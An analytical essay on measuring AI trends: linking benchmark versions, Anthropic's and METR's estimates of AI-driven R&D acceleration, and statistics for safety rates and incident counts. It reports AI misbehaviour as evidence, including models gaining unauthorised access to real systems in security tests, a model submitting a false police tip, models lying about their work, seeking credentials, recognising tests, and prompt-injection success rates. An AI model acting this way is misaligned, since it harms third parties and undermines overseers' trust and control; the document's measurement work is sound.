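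The choice of models matters as well as the number. They should come from several developers and cover the range of scores in the trend, since five similar models give little evidence of whether the shift depends on ability. They also need to score in the middle range on both versions, because an error of one percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by 0.21 at 95%.

Running the overlap on five leading models could cost $25,000 to $50,000, based on The Decoder's report that version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 to run for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. The best time to run it is when the new version appears, before a dispute depends on the link between versions. Waiting can make the overlap impossible, because developers withdraw old models.

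### Recomputing history, starting again or publishing both

Recomputing an index's whole history gives readers one consistent series. Epoch AI does this with the ECI by fitting all the data together, so a new benchmark can change an old model's score even if nobody has retested that model. Epoch AI may also change the two reference scores that set the scale. These revisions use all the latest information, but a reader who returns to a chart after six months may find that its earlier values have changed.

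Starting a new series takes less work and avoids doubtful links, but it loses the long window just when a longer one would be most useful. The website Globaia charted AI progress with the Intelligence Index until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because version 5 of the index had new scores only for the newest models and could no longer show the period since 2023.

Publishing both is usually the best choice, and Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction. Alongside version 5, it launched a Progress Index, which uses an item response model to put language models released since November 2022 on one scale. The Intelligence Index still ranks current models, while Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time. NAEP also has separate assessments for current results and long-term trends, but it kept giving pupils the old test. The Progress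 Index instead links changing tests statistically, so its trend is only as good as the overlap and the item response model.

An index maintained by someone else needs similar care. In his gallery of language models, Sebastian Raschka keeps dated scores from version 4.3.2 of one such index in a separate field from version 5.0 scores, and marks the new score as not available if a model doesn't have one. This leaves gaps, but it helps keep readers from mistaking a change of version for progress.

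### When to end a series

A series should end while the old test can still distinguish the best models, because linking it to a new test after saturation means comparing scores that are all near the ceiling. One workable rule is to introduce the successor when a frontier model first passes 80% of the highest achievable score, and to end the old series when two frontier models in a row pass 95% of it. The highest achievable score may be well below 100%, since a test whose answer key is wrong on 10% of questions has a ceiling near 90%. Setting the thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values, because it prevents people from switching tests in response to a disappointing result.

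Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, from version 4.2 of its index because models had saturated it. It also said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent model launches, then brought some forward because the frontier was moving so fast. Both reasons are sensible, but they make the date of a revision depend on the results. A trend that uses the index would be easier to defend if revisions followed a schedule.

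### Keeping old versions public

A *data vintage* is a data set as it stood on a particular date. Risbey and colleagues needed old vintages to judge the early claims of a pause in warming, and judging claims about AI trends requires the same kind of archive. A forecast about version 4.1.1 can't be judged fairly using version 5, and a claim from last year may depend on scores that have since changed.

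The most useful format is a table with a row for each model and a column for each vintage. Differences along a row are revisions, since the model is the same, while differences down a column are estimates of progress. The series that readers saw runs diagonally through the table, because it consists of the latest score available at each date.

To rebuild an old vintage, the owner needs to keep the scores, the question list, the prompts, the model settings, the name of the grader and every answer. With saved answers, a team can regrade a model after its developer has withdrawn it. In November, Artificial Analysis improved the grading of a physics benchmark, CritPt v2, and regraded every model on it. The owner also needs to record the reference point of any rating scale, because the same rating can mean something different if that point changes. In June, Artificial Analysis set human experts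 at 1,000 on GDPval-AA, its benchmark of office work, and in September it tied the scale to an AI model at 1,600.

Publishing a benchmark in full conflicts with keeping its questions out of training data. Private questions or hidden answers account for 60% of the weight in version 5. An owner can still leave the questions with an outside archive and publish, by question number, which ones each model got right and wrong. Those results are enough for common-question linking.

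Corrections should also have a date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 begins with a list of changes made two days after publication. One corrects the effort level for Fable 5's best result on a benchmark from "max" to "high". Without that entry, someone who repeated the test at "max" a year later could have mistaken a difference in score for a change in the model.

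## Adding new models: the acceleration estimate for Anthropic's models

Each new model enters a trend at the end of the window, where it has the most weight. One of Anthropic's safety commitments depends on how much faster its models are improving. Anthropic and METR estimated this repeatedly during 2026, and the set of models changed as new ones appeared.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, AI could reach this threshold either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic summarizes the second route as compressing two years of progress into one. The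 company worries about a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

Only acceleration caused by AI counts, but a company can also speed up by hiring people, buying computing power or improving its tools. Anthropic therefore uses its capability trend mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If the trend has not become steeper, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not speeding up its progress. A steeper trend needs further investigation to find the cause.

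### How Anthropic builds the index

Anthropic's index, the AECI, is a modified version of Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Anthropic fits it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so the link between the two is weak. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

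Anthropic turns the scores into a slope ratio in three steps:

1. Treat each thinking or effort setting of a model as a separate model, and keep only the one with the highest score.
2. Keep only Anthropic's own frontier models.
3. Choose a breakpoint, fit one line before it and one after it, and calculate the slope ratio.

The first step can make the trend too steep, because a model with five effort settings has five chances of a lucky score, while an older model with one setting has one. The bias is probably small because the settings share most of their errors, but it affects the newest models most.

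The newest score is also the least certain, because most benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview. To draw error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, estimates from random 80% subsets vary half as much as estimates from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. Anthropic already calls its error bars quite large, but unless it corrected for this difference, they are too narrow.

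### A high model or a faster pace

In April, Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. The lowest ratio came from the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's chart.

The width of that range gives some information about what happened. The table shows two invented series of ten evenly spaced models. In one, progress is steady except that the last model is two steps' worth of progress above the trend. In the other, the pace doubles at the seventh model and stays there. The two lines are fitted separately, and both include the model at the breakpoint.

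| Breakpoint | Ratio if only the last model is high | Ratio if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Three models before the last | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Two models before the last | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| One model before the last | 3.0 | 1.7 |

A lasting change of pace gives similar ratios at all three breakpoints, while a single high model gives very different ones. Anthropic's largest ratio was 2.3 times its smallest, which looks more like the effect of a single high model. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend. Todd similarly wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview was one data point and might reflect a rise in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

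Anthropic also ran a *walk-forward* check. For each earlier release date, it refitted the whole index using only the data available then and checked whether the newest model seemed to break the trend. If most models had looked like a break when they were new, Mythos Preview's apparent break would not be unusual. This is a good test for an estimate that depends so heavily on its last point, but the card gives no separate result for it, such as the number of earlier models that produced a ratio above 1.86.

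The card is also inconsistent about how robust the ratio is. Anthropic reports in one place that removing families of benchmarks or groups of models left the ratio relatively stable, but writes in the conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" when the data or methods change. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

### Why Anthropic did not credit the bend to AI

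Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It gave four reasons:

- **Human research.** Interviews with the people involved suggested that they had made the main advances without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.
- **Timing.** The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models. Nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.
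- **Limited effect of productivity.** Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that the overall effect was less than a doubling.
- **Shrinking claims.** Staff made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. On closer inspection, each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind.

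The third reason contains a rough conversion between productivity and progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress through productivity alone would take an uplift about ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

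Even the fourfold figure may be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it as the benefit Anthropic would get, without AI, if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now, and considers an uplift that large very unlikely.

The timing argument was sound in April, but it became weaker with every later model. By the autumn, Anthropic was measuring models built while its researchers had access to Mythos Preview. The company found that it had not reached the threshold mainly because it judged, qualitatively, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

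### The estimates that followed

The next models show how much the line depends on the second step, keeping only models that advance the frontier. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and is much less capable, so the April rules would exclude it from the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with much less computing power than its trend in training compute would imply, which could explain the gap. A line fitted only to frontier models would not reflect this difference.

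Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7, and METR's in November was 1.9. These three numbers are not good evidence that the acceleration is itself increasing, because the first is a lower bound and the other two are central estimates. Anthropic had also already obtained 1.86 in April, with a break at Opus 4.5.

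Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so Haiku 5.5 is unlikely to have advanced the company's frontier, but its system card was still an occasion to publish a new ratio. Each system card is another look at the same trend, so a threshold for raising an alarm has to allow for repeated looks, for example by error spending.

### METR's estimate in November

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified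 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

METR's ratio is almost the same as the April ratio for a break at Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only a month after METR's breakpoint. The slopes are also similar, since dprkay uses 29 points a year for the recent part of METR's chart, which implies about 15 before the break, and the April figures were 28.8 and 15.5. Anthropic may have changed the index in between, so the points are not strictly comparable, but the pace that Mythos Preview suggested in April seems to have continued for six more months. This is much better evidence of acceleration than the April estimate.

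METR's acceleration estimate was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. Infobae reported that METR attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

The internal models raise the ratio by 0.2. Mowshowitz points out that they also rule out the argument, possible with public models alone, that scores jumped at Mythos Preview and then grew at the old pace. Six months after the jump, scores growing at 15.5 points a year would be only about 7 points lower than scores growing at 29. Because this gap grows with time, the most recent models are the most useful for telling a jump from a faster pace.

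There may still have been a jump as well as a change in slope. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different lines. One version has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In another, the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to allow time for training and for researchers to learn to use a new model, and is 1.69 times the earlier rate. dprkay thinks the pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and may have doubled only recently, but says the whole pattern could be noise.

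The table collects the ratios that different choices give.

| Models and lines | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models up to Mythos Preview, three breakpoints | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Anthropic's models, as given in the Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models with newer unreleased ones, break in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same chart with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| The same chart with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
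| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's full range of alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

All of these values are above 1, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up. The evidence that its pace has doubled is much weaker, because METR's alternative choices lower the ratio to as little as 1.1, well below the bottom of its 95% interval.

The baseline is another reason for caution, because METR warns that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. The warning appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than the baseline suggests, the acceleration estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6. METR also lists errors that would make its estimate too low, such as the AECI sometimes growing more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

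Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay quotes a comment in the report from one Anthropic researcher: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

### One company catching up

After METR published its report, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration could be real without the whole field having sped up again. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist attributes the public ECI's acceleration in 2024 to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic benefited about a year later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

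Suppose OpenAI doubled its pace from 6 to 12 points a year in 2024 and took the lead, and Anthropic then doubled its pace from 7 to 14 at the end of 2025 and overtook it. Each company has a slope ratio of 2, but at the second break the frontier's pace rises only from 12 to 14, a ratio of 1.2. We therefore can't multiply the two companies' ratios and conclude that the field now moves four times as fast.

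The ratio of 1.4 for all developers' models fits this argument fairly well, since catching up should produce a smaller ratio for the field than for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In the second case, competitors' scores would overstate their capability. If those competitors held the lead before Anthropic did, the frontier would look too high at the start of the recent window, and its growth would look too slow. The weak link between public and internal scores in the AECI could cause an error in either direction.

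nostalgebraist also objects to crediting AI coding agents with Anthropic's speedup, since nobody credits them with OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were far less capable. This is a strong objection for late 2025. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration at that time. It is weaker for October 2026, when METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, partly on the basis of interviews and internal data that outsiders can't see.

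If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should settle at the new level, much as OpenAI's did. If AI is driving the progress, each better model should speed up development of the next, and the line should keep getting steeper. METR's data cover only a year after the break, which is too short to distinguish a steeper straight line from a gentle curve.

Todd raises the same question about revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. Some of that growth came from taking customers from OpenAI. Once Anthropic has most of the market, its revenue growth may fall to OpenAI's rate, or its revenue may keep growing tenfold a year and speed up the whole industry's growth.

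### Has AI doubled the pace?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

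Brinsa's criticism is fair, because with an uncertainty this large, a central estimate of 1.97 is no evidence that the true value is below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

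Mowshowitz reports that by November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably been reached. METR's central figures don't quite establish this. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

The answer also depends on what would have happened without AI. METR notes that diminishing returns make a marked acceleration surprising, since other inputs would have to grow a lot to produce one. Suppose the pace is now 1.9 times its old level but would have fallen to 0.9 times that level without AI. AI has then more than doubled the pace. A flat trend also does not completely rule out an effect of AI, because AI may be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Whoever sets the threshold needs to specify whether "doubling" is relative to the past pace or to what the pace would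 be now without AI.

Staff surveys give a lower figure. In October, employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under the exponent of 0.19 from Anthropic's April estimate, a twelvefold productivity gain makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and the exponent is only as reliable as the rough statement it comes from.

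Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they were necessary to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

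### Rules for adding models

Much of the disagreement over this estimate comes from decisions that someone could have made before the models existed.

A frontier-only rule excluded Opus 4.7 but would have included it if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview. One remedy is to fit a separate line for each class of model. dprkay's line for the Opus models, which uses two earlier Sonnets to fill gaps, has recently risen by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The Opus line starts lower but rises faster, so the two would soon cross, and at least one of these rates can't last. dprkay suggests that Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos models' outputs. A plan that reports only the frontier would miss this narrowing gap. It also needs to state in advance whether the line may jump when a company introduces a larger class of model.

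Each model should enter the estimate only once, with a setting chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on its score, such as the highest effort available. The same applies to versions of one model from different stages of training. dprkay infers that two of METR's unreleased entries are versions of models that Anthropic released. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, so counting both versions adds very little information.

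A plan can date models by the end of training, first internal use or public release, as long as it uses the same kind of date throughout. These dates can be weeks apart. Anthropic gave its staff a first version of Mythos Preview on February 24 and announced the model on April 7, six weeks later. If a year of growth gives a ratio of 1.9 when the last model has an internal date and all the others have release dates, moving the last model to a release date six weeks later reduces the ratio to 1.7. This change is as large as the difference between the Haiku 5.5 card and METR's estimate.

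Anthropic's April rule moves the breakpoints forward with every new frontier model, so the faster period gradually becomes part of the baseline. In the invented series where the pace doubles at the seventh model, a breakpoint three models before the last gives a ratio of 2.0 at first. After seven more models at the doubled pace, the same rule gives 1.3. A company's ratio could therefore fall back below a safety threshold even if its pace never slowed.

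A fixed date, like METR's October 2025, avoids this problem. But METR's staff arrived four months after Anthropic had published a chart of the bend, so they would already have known about the bend when they chose the date. For future estimates, an outside group could fix the breakpoint and the baseline before the next model appears and keep both for a stated period. Also publishing the ratio for neighbouring dates would show how much it depends on the date chosen.

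Leaving unreleased models out of the estimate would let a company flatten its measured trend by delaying a release, and the threshold concerns the pace of development, not sales. But outsiders can't reproduce an estimate that includes unreleased models. The simplest solution is to publish two ratios, one from public models, which anyone can check, and one from all models, with an outside evaluator confirming the list.

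The second ratio needs unreleased models in both periods. According to The Indian Express, METR included four unreleased models, one from 2022 and three from the second half of 2026, so none was from the baseline window of March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic also had stronger internal models in October 2025, leaving them out makes the recent window start too low and the ratio too high. A company can prevent this by recording every large training run when it starts, including its purpose and planned end date, and giving the evaluator the complete list.

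## Windows for safety metrics and incident counts

Capability trends track the best score so far, but safety trends usually track a rate of bad behaviour in tests or a count of harmful incidents. Testers can choose how many trials to use for a rate, but not how many incidents happen, and some incidents become known months later.

### The previous model, an older model or a fixed limit

Suppose a company tests every model on 400 harmful requests and records the percentage it handles safely. The first model scores 97%, and each of the next five scores two points lower than the one before. The company could require a new model to score no more than three points below the previous model, no more than three points below the first model, or at least 90%.

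| Release | Safe responses | Compared with previous model | Compared with first model | 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 97% | | | pass |
| Second | 95% | pass | pass | pass |
| Third | 93% | pass | fail | pass |
| Fourth | 91% | pass | fail | pass |
| Fifth | 89% | pass | fail | fail |
| Sixth | 87% | pass | fail | fail |

All five later releases pass the "no worse than before" rule, yet the score falls by ten points and unsafe responses rise from 3% to 13%. The rule fails because the baseline gets worse along with the models. Replacing the three-point allowance with a significance test doesn't help, because none of the two-point drops is significant at the 5% level with 400 requests per model, even though the total drop is more than five standard errors.

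A comparison with the previous model is still useful to customers, who want to know what an upgrade will change. Comparing each new model with the same older one reveals slow drift, but the developer has to keep the older model available and rerun it whenever the test changes. The older model can also be too easy to beat. In an Anthropic hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. That is a large improvement, but few people would consider 30% acceptable.

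A fixed limit addresses whether a rate is acceptable, but only for one version of a test. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 9% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, and a stronger version succeeded in 57%. With a limit of 10%, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second.

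None of these reference points corrects for models that recognise tests. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a measured rate can improve from one release to the next while behaviour in real use stays the same.

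### What recent system cards compare

A table in the September card shows how often models responded to harmful requests without helping. The first column of results is for the model alone. The second is for Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, which adds a *system prompt* (standing instructions that include safety rules).

| Model, in order of release | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
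| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Without a system prompt, the rate fell with every release. The first two drops were only about 0.3 points each, but the share of harmful responses rose from 3.1% to 5.3% over the whole series. The models belong to different product lines, so this isn't just a sequence of upgrades, but the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 alone is 2.3 points.

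The decline is probably less serious than it looks. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 is back at the level of Fable 5, so the problem mainly affects developers who use the model without adding their own safety instructions. Anthropic also grades this test strictly. Most of the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request and then give details meant to reduce harm.

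A second series in the card shows how an imprecise test can hide drift. In long conversations about child safety, without a system prompt, the four models responded appropriately 88%, 88%, 86% and 84% of the time. Anthropic describes the latest result as within the margin of error of recent models. Even the whole four-point drop is within the margin, which is about 8 points for the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But the data are also compatible with a real drop of nearly 12 points.

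Medical researchers use a *non-inferiority test*, in which a treatment passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than a stated allowance. If the allowance were 5 points, Fable 5.1 would not pass until Anthropic had run more conversations. Under this rule, a company can't pass a model by running a small test.

The choice of reference model can also change whether a model looks better or worse. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. When Anthropic's policy experts discuss in the card how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful conversations, they compare it only with Mythos 5 and find the two similar in most areas.

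Verbal ratings can also hide a trend, because a label that covers a range can stay the same through several increases. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, it rated the risk from Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which it had also rated very low, and found no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing real incidents rather than a change in test scores.

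The September card also has a longer series covering every model released since Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which a model clearly lied about its own work. In environments that all the models shared, the rate fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The longer series shows that behaviour improved over several releases, which a comparison with one predecessor could not have shown.

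However, a fixed set of environments can miss new problems. Another classifier flagged episodes in which a model used or sought credentials it should not have. It flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes in a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes over the model's full training mix, which included newer environments. The fixed set is better for measuring change, but a developer also needs to report results from the full mix, which is better for finding new problems.

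### Exposure

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for an incident, such as conversations, hours of agent work or test runs. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. If use of a model triples while its incident rate halves, the number of incidents rises by 50%. The rate is a better measure of the model's behaviour than the count, which better measures how much harm people experience.

The choice of exposure can greatly change an incident rate. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of 21 incidents per million transcripts. After finding a fourth incident, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. The rate for this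 larger set is 0.008 per million, about 2,600 times lower. Most of the additional transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an incident, so the lower rate is little guide to how models behave when they do have internet access.

Results also depend on the unit of counting. One of the four incidents consisted of four runs that attacked the same target, so the total is either four incidents or seven runs. Similarly, with extra safeguards on, the weaker prompt-injection attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts against Fable 5.1 but in 18 of 40 scenarios, because it had 200 attempts at each scenario.

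### A rise from 3 incidents to 8

Suppose a company records 3 incidents in one quarter and 8 in the next, with equal exposure. If the underlying rate has not changed and the incidents are independent, each of the 11 was equally likely to fall in either quarter. The chance that at least 8 fell in the second is the chance of at least 8 heads in 11 coin tosses:

(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 232 / 2048 = 0.11.

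This probability is one-sided, so it counts only increases. The rate appears to have risen 2.7-fold, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.64 to about 16, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest fall to a very large rise. Starting from 3 incidents, the count would have to reach 10 for the one-sided probability to drop below 5%.

The evidence is weaker still if someone picked this rise because it was the largest in eight quarters. Eight quarters contain seven quarter-to-quarter changes, and if the true rate stayed at 5.5 incidents a quarter, at least one of those changes would be an increase of five or more about half the time.

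If use of the model doubled between the two quarters and the incident rate per use stayed the same, each incident had a two-thirds chance of falling in the second quarter. The probability that at least 8 of the 11 incidents would fall in that quarter is then 0.47, so the rise is not evidence that the model's behaviour got worse.

Incidents are often not independent, so large jumps are more common than these figures imply. All four of Anthropic's security incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left internet access open. A single such error can produce several incidents in one quarter and none in the next. Counting separate causes as well as incidents shows these clusters.

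A count of zero also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. If a quarter passes with no incidents, the rate could still be as high as 3 per quarter, because at that rate 5% of quarters would have none.

### Why the newest quarter looks safe

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The website's records showed the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

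The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. Anthropic published an account two days later. Anyone who counted publicly known incidents for July to September on October 1 would have missed this one.

The table shows how such delays affect a trend. Suppose exactly 20 incidents happen every quarter, and 30% of them are known by the end of that quarter. The share known rises to 60% one quarter later, 85% after two quarters, and 100% after three.

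| Quarter | Incidents that happened | Known at the end of the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 17 |
| Third | 20 | 12 |
| Fourth | 20 | 6 |

Incidents seem to have fallen by 70% in a year when nothing changed. The error is largest at the end of the window, where it distorts the slope most.

The simplest remedy is to leave the most recent quarters out of the trend until reports have had time to arrive. Another is to compare counts at the same age. In this example, the company knew of 6 fourth-quarter incidents when that quarter ended, and it would compare them with the number it knew of when each earlier quarter ended, which was also 6. This gives an up-to-date comparison, but the company must record both when each incident happened and when it discovered it.

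A third option is to scale up the latest count. Dividing 6 by 0.30 gives the correct total of 20, but the estimate is imprecise because one more known incident would raise it by 3.3.

These corrections assume that incidents come to light at a steady pace, but they often don't. Anthropic began reviewing its security-test transcripts on July 23, and the earliest incidents it reported a week later dated from April. In August, more than four months after the first quarter ended, it found one from January, which raised that quarter's count from zero to one. A chart by date of discovery would show a jump in July and August only because Anthropic had started looking.

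A company that improves its monitoring will usually appear to become less safe for a while, because it finds more incidents. Readers can recognise this more easily if the company publishes how much it searched beside each count, as Anthropic did when it gave the number of transcripts.

### The surge in recorded software vulnerabilities

The number of publicly recorded security flaws in software rose sharply in 2026. METR's *Q* (2026), an August study of the pace of discovery in several fields, compares 2026 with 2025. The last column converts each partial year to a full-year rate. OpenSSL and cURL are widely used programs for encrypting and transferring data.

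| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | 2026 data to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 | 10.9 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 | June 24 | 8.3 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 | 2.5 times |

Shorter windows show larger increases. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. That is about twice the increase in METR's longer window. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, 39 times the 11 fixed in an equivalent update a year earlier. A single month or update can be unrepresentative because companies release fixes in batches and the records give the date of disclosure rather than discovery.

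The surge itself is too large and widespread to be an effect of the window. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical flaws rose to more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Comparing with the previous record is stricter than comparing with an average month. METR found that the more severe categories also grew, though generally less than the total.

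The role of AI is harder to measure. AI is credited in the records with finding 15 of the 36 cURL flaws but only 26 of Microsoft's, or 1.3%. People often don't record the tools they used, so these counts are probably too low. METR suggests that the surge could simply reflect heavy spending on searches, including conventional searches by people worried about AI.

These records count discovered flaws, many of which had probably existed for years. The relevant exposure is the effort people put into searching for flaws, which nobody measures well. A rise in discoveries can make software safer if developers fix the flaws before attackers use them.

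Counts of exploited flaws are closer to a measure of harm, and they grew much more slowly. METR quotes figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that recorded flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while flaws known to have been exploited rose by 10%. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck attributed 1,061 of the recorded flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws could still be exploited noticeably more or less often than others.

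Reporting delay affects this comparison too. A flaw disclosed in June has had little time to appear in a list of exploited flaws compiled in July, and VulnCheck warns that exploitation can follow months or years after disclosure. The low growth in exploitation is encouraging, but the figure could rise as later cases are added.

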